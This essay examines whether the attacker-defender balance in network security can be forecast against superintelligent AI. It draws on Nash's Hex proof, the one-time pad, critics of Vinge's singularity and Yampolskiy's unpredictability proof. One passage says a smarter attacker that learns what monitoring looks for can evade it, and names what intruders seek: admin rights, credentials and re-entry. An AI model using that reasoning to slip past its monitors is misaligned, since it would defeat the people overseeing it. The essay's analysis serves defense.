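In the late 1940s the mathematician John Nash proved that the first player can always win at Hex. The proof starts by supposing that the second player has a winning strategy. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow that strategy as if playing second. If the strategy calls for a cell the first player already holds, the first player can place a stone anywhere else, since an extra stone never hurts. Both players would then have a winning strategy, which is impossible, so the second player has none. Because Hex has no draws, the first player must have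 one.

The proof doesn't give the winning strategy, and nobody knows one that works on boards of every size. Computers have found winning strategies only for small boards. Even so, a beginner can be certain which of two perfect players would win.

The result depends heavily on the rules. Many people play Hex with a swap rule that lets the second player take the first player's opening stone. A perfect second player takes the stone if it is a winning move and leaves it otherwise, so the game becomes a win for the second player. Changes to the rules of network security, such as giving software makers a new model a month before anyone else, could matter just as much.

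Nobody has a proof like Nash's for network security, and his method wouldn't carry over. It requires both sides to want the same kind of thing, but attackers and defenders want different things. It also requires that an extra move never hurts, but an extra patch can stop 400 people from working.

Cryptography provides a guarantee against an attacker of any intelligence. Suppose the distributor wants to send a salary figure, 4200, to its bank. Both hold the same secret random key, 7935. The distributor adds them digit by digit, ignoring carries, and sends 1135. The bank subtracts the key the same way and gets 4200. This is a one-time pad, which Claude Shannon proved unbreakable in the 1940s.

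An attacker who intercepts 1135 can't work out the salary. The key 7935 gives 4200, but the key 2246 would give 9999, and every other four-digit number also has exactly one key that fits. Since all 10,000 keys are equally likely, the message reveals nothing except its length, even to a smarter attacker or one with a faster computer.

The guarantee covers only secrecy, and it holds only if the key is random, secret, never reused and as long as the message. Soviet agencies reused some of their keys in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic. An attacker could also photograph the key or read the salary on the accountant's screen. Even without knowing the salary, an attacker who can alter the message could change 1135 to 2135, and the bank would read 5200.

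Some things about a contest with greater minds can be known in advance. For example, no amount of intelligence is enough to break the encryption of a properly used one-time pad. But the pad can protect only a small part of what a company has to secure, and the key has to reach the recipient safely before anyone can use it.

### Critics of the strong claim

Several of Vinge's readers denied that forecasting fails altogether. The economist Robin Hanson's 1998 *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* collected comments from thirteen people and Vinge's replies. In one of the comments, *Singularity and Predictability*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that he was not at all sure superintelligence would make the future unpredictable. He expected, for example, that if several independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behavior predictable.

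In a network, for example, an attacker who wants the payroll has a reason to take the easiest route to it, however intelligent the attacker is. If one route becomes harder, we can expect attackers to use others more, and the defender can prepare for that.

Intermediate goals are also easier to predict than methods. In a LessWrong thought experiment, people find a huge alien machine. They could recognize its pipes and superconducting cables as good ways to move material and energy, even without knowing what the machine was for. Similarly, administrator rights, more credentials and a way to get back in are useful to intruders whatever they plan to do afterward. A defender can watch for these without knowing which method the intruder will use.

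Hal Finney, another participant in the mailing-list discussion, thought that even insects predict people to some extent. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, and this simple rule works well enough. Lice and cockroaches thrive around people without understanding them.

An attacker who knows what behavior the defender's monitoring looks for can avoid it, and a smarter attacker is more likely to find out. Predictions about an opponent's behavior are therefore less reliable than predictions about someone who has no reason to evade them. The one-time pad doesn't have this weakness, because its secrecy doesn't depend on what the attacker chooses to do.

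Vinge summarized Hanson's own objection this way: a creature with human-level understanding can grasp higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Hanson also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept smart people from thinking past a certain point. Vinge agreed that people should keep speculating, and wrote that doing so was "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly.

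Hanson's objection works well for general principles, but less well for the numbers on which the balance depends. People can understand why matched skill cancels out or why an intercepted one-time pad message reveals nothing. But they can't work out how many flaws a smarter mind will find in a browser just from knowing in general how it searches for them.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims to have proved that AI is unpredictable. His argument has four steps:

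1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This is impossible, because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" what specific actions a system will take. People can still predict some actions of a system that is unpredictable in this sense. For example, we can predict that a perfect Connect Four player will open in the middle column, because only that move guarantees a win.

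The third step is also questionable. A person with a copy of the system could run it, see what it decides, and make the same decision without being any smarter. The argument is more convincing if the person has to predict the decision without help from a machine, which is how Arbital states the principle.

Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and that people may be able to predict a system's overall result without knowing the steps. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some simple simulated systems are predictable when described more coarsely, even though nobody can foresee their details without running them.

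He then concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. This may be right for an AI acting freely in the real world, but it doesn't follow from the proof alone. The distributor and its bank can keep a salary secret with a one-time pad without predicting anything an eavesdropper will do. The proof is also of little use for judging the offense-defense balance, because it applies equally to an attacking and a defending superintelligence.

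### Ordinary reasons for forecasting errors

The AI systems of 2026 are still well within what people can study. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running faster, from a strong form that differs in kind. He doubted that a thousand years of thinking would give a dog's mind any human insight. Mozilla's experience with Firefox fits the weak form, because the AI found flaws much faster than people had, but none that an elite researcher couldn't have found. Attackers using AI have also relied mostly on familiar methods. For such systems, forecasters can measure what a model does today and extrapolate for a year or so.

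Such forecasts still go wrong, but usually for reasons other than the difficulty of understanding smarter minds. Few people know what intelligence agencies and criminal groups spend on attacks, or what companies would have to spend to stop those attacks. If each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, a ratio that we estimate at 1 could be anywhere from 0.01 to 100.

The balance in 2028 also depends partly on who gets the best models first, and forecasters don't know what company executives and governments will decide about access. Many intrusions stay secret, and benchmarks stop being informative once models solve nearly all the tasks in them.

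All these problems would exist even if every hacker were human. In 2017, long before AI agents could break into a company by themselves, specialists were already arguing over whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Better records would settle some of these questions, since somebody already knows what each agency spends and which intrusions succeeded. But records could not show what methods future AI systems will use.

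A forecaster can therefore reduce the ordinary errors by collecting better data, but more data helps less with a system much smarter than any tested so far. Against such a system, a defender would do better to look for goals that no attacker could reach, as the distributor did when it fixed the list of accounts its agent could pay.
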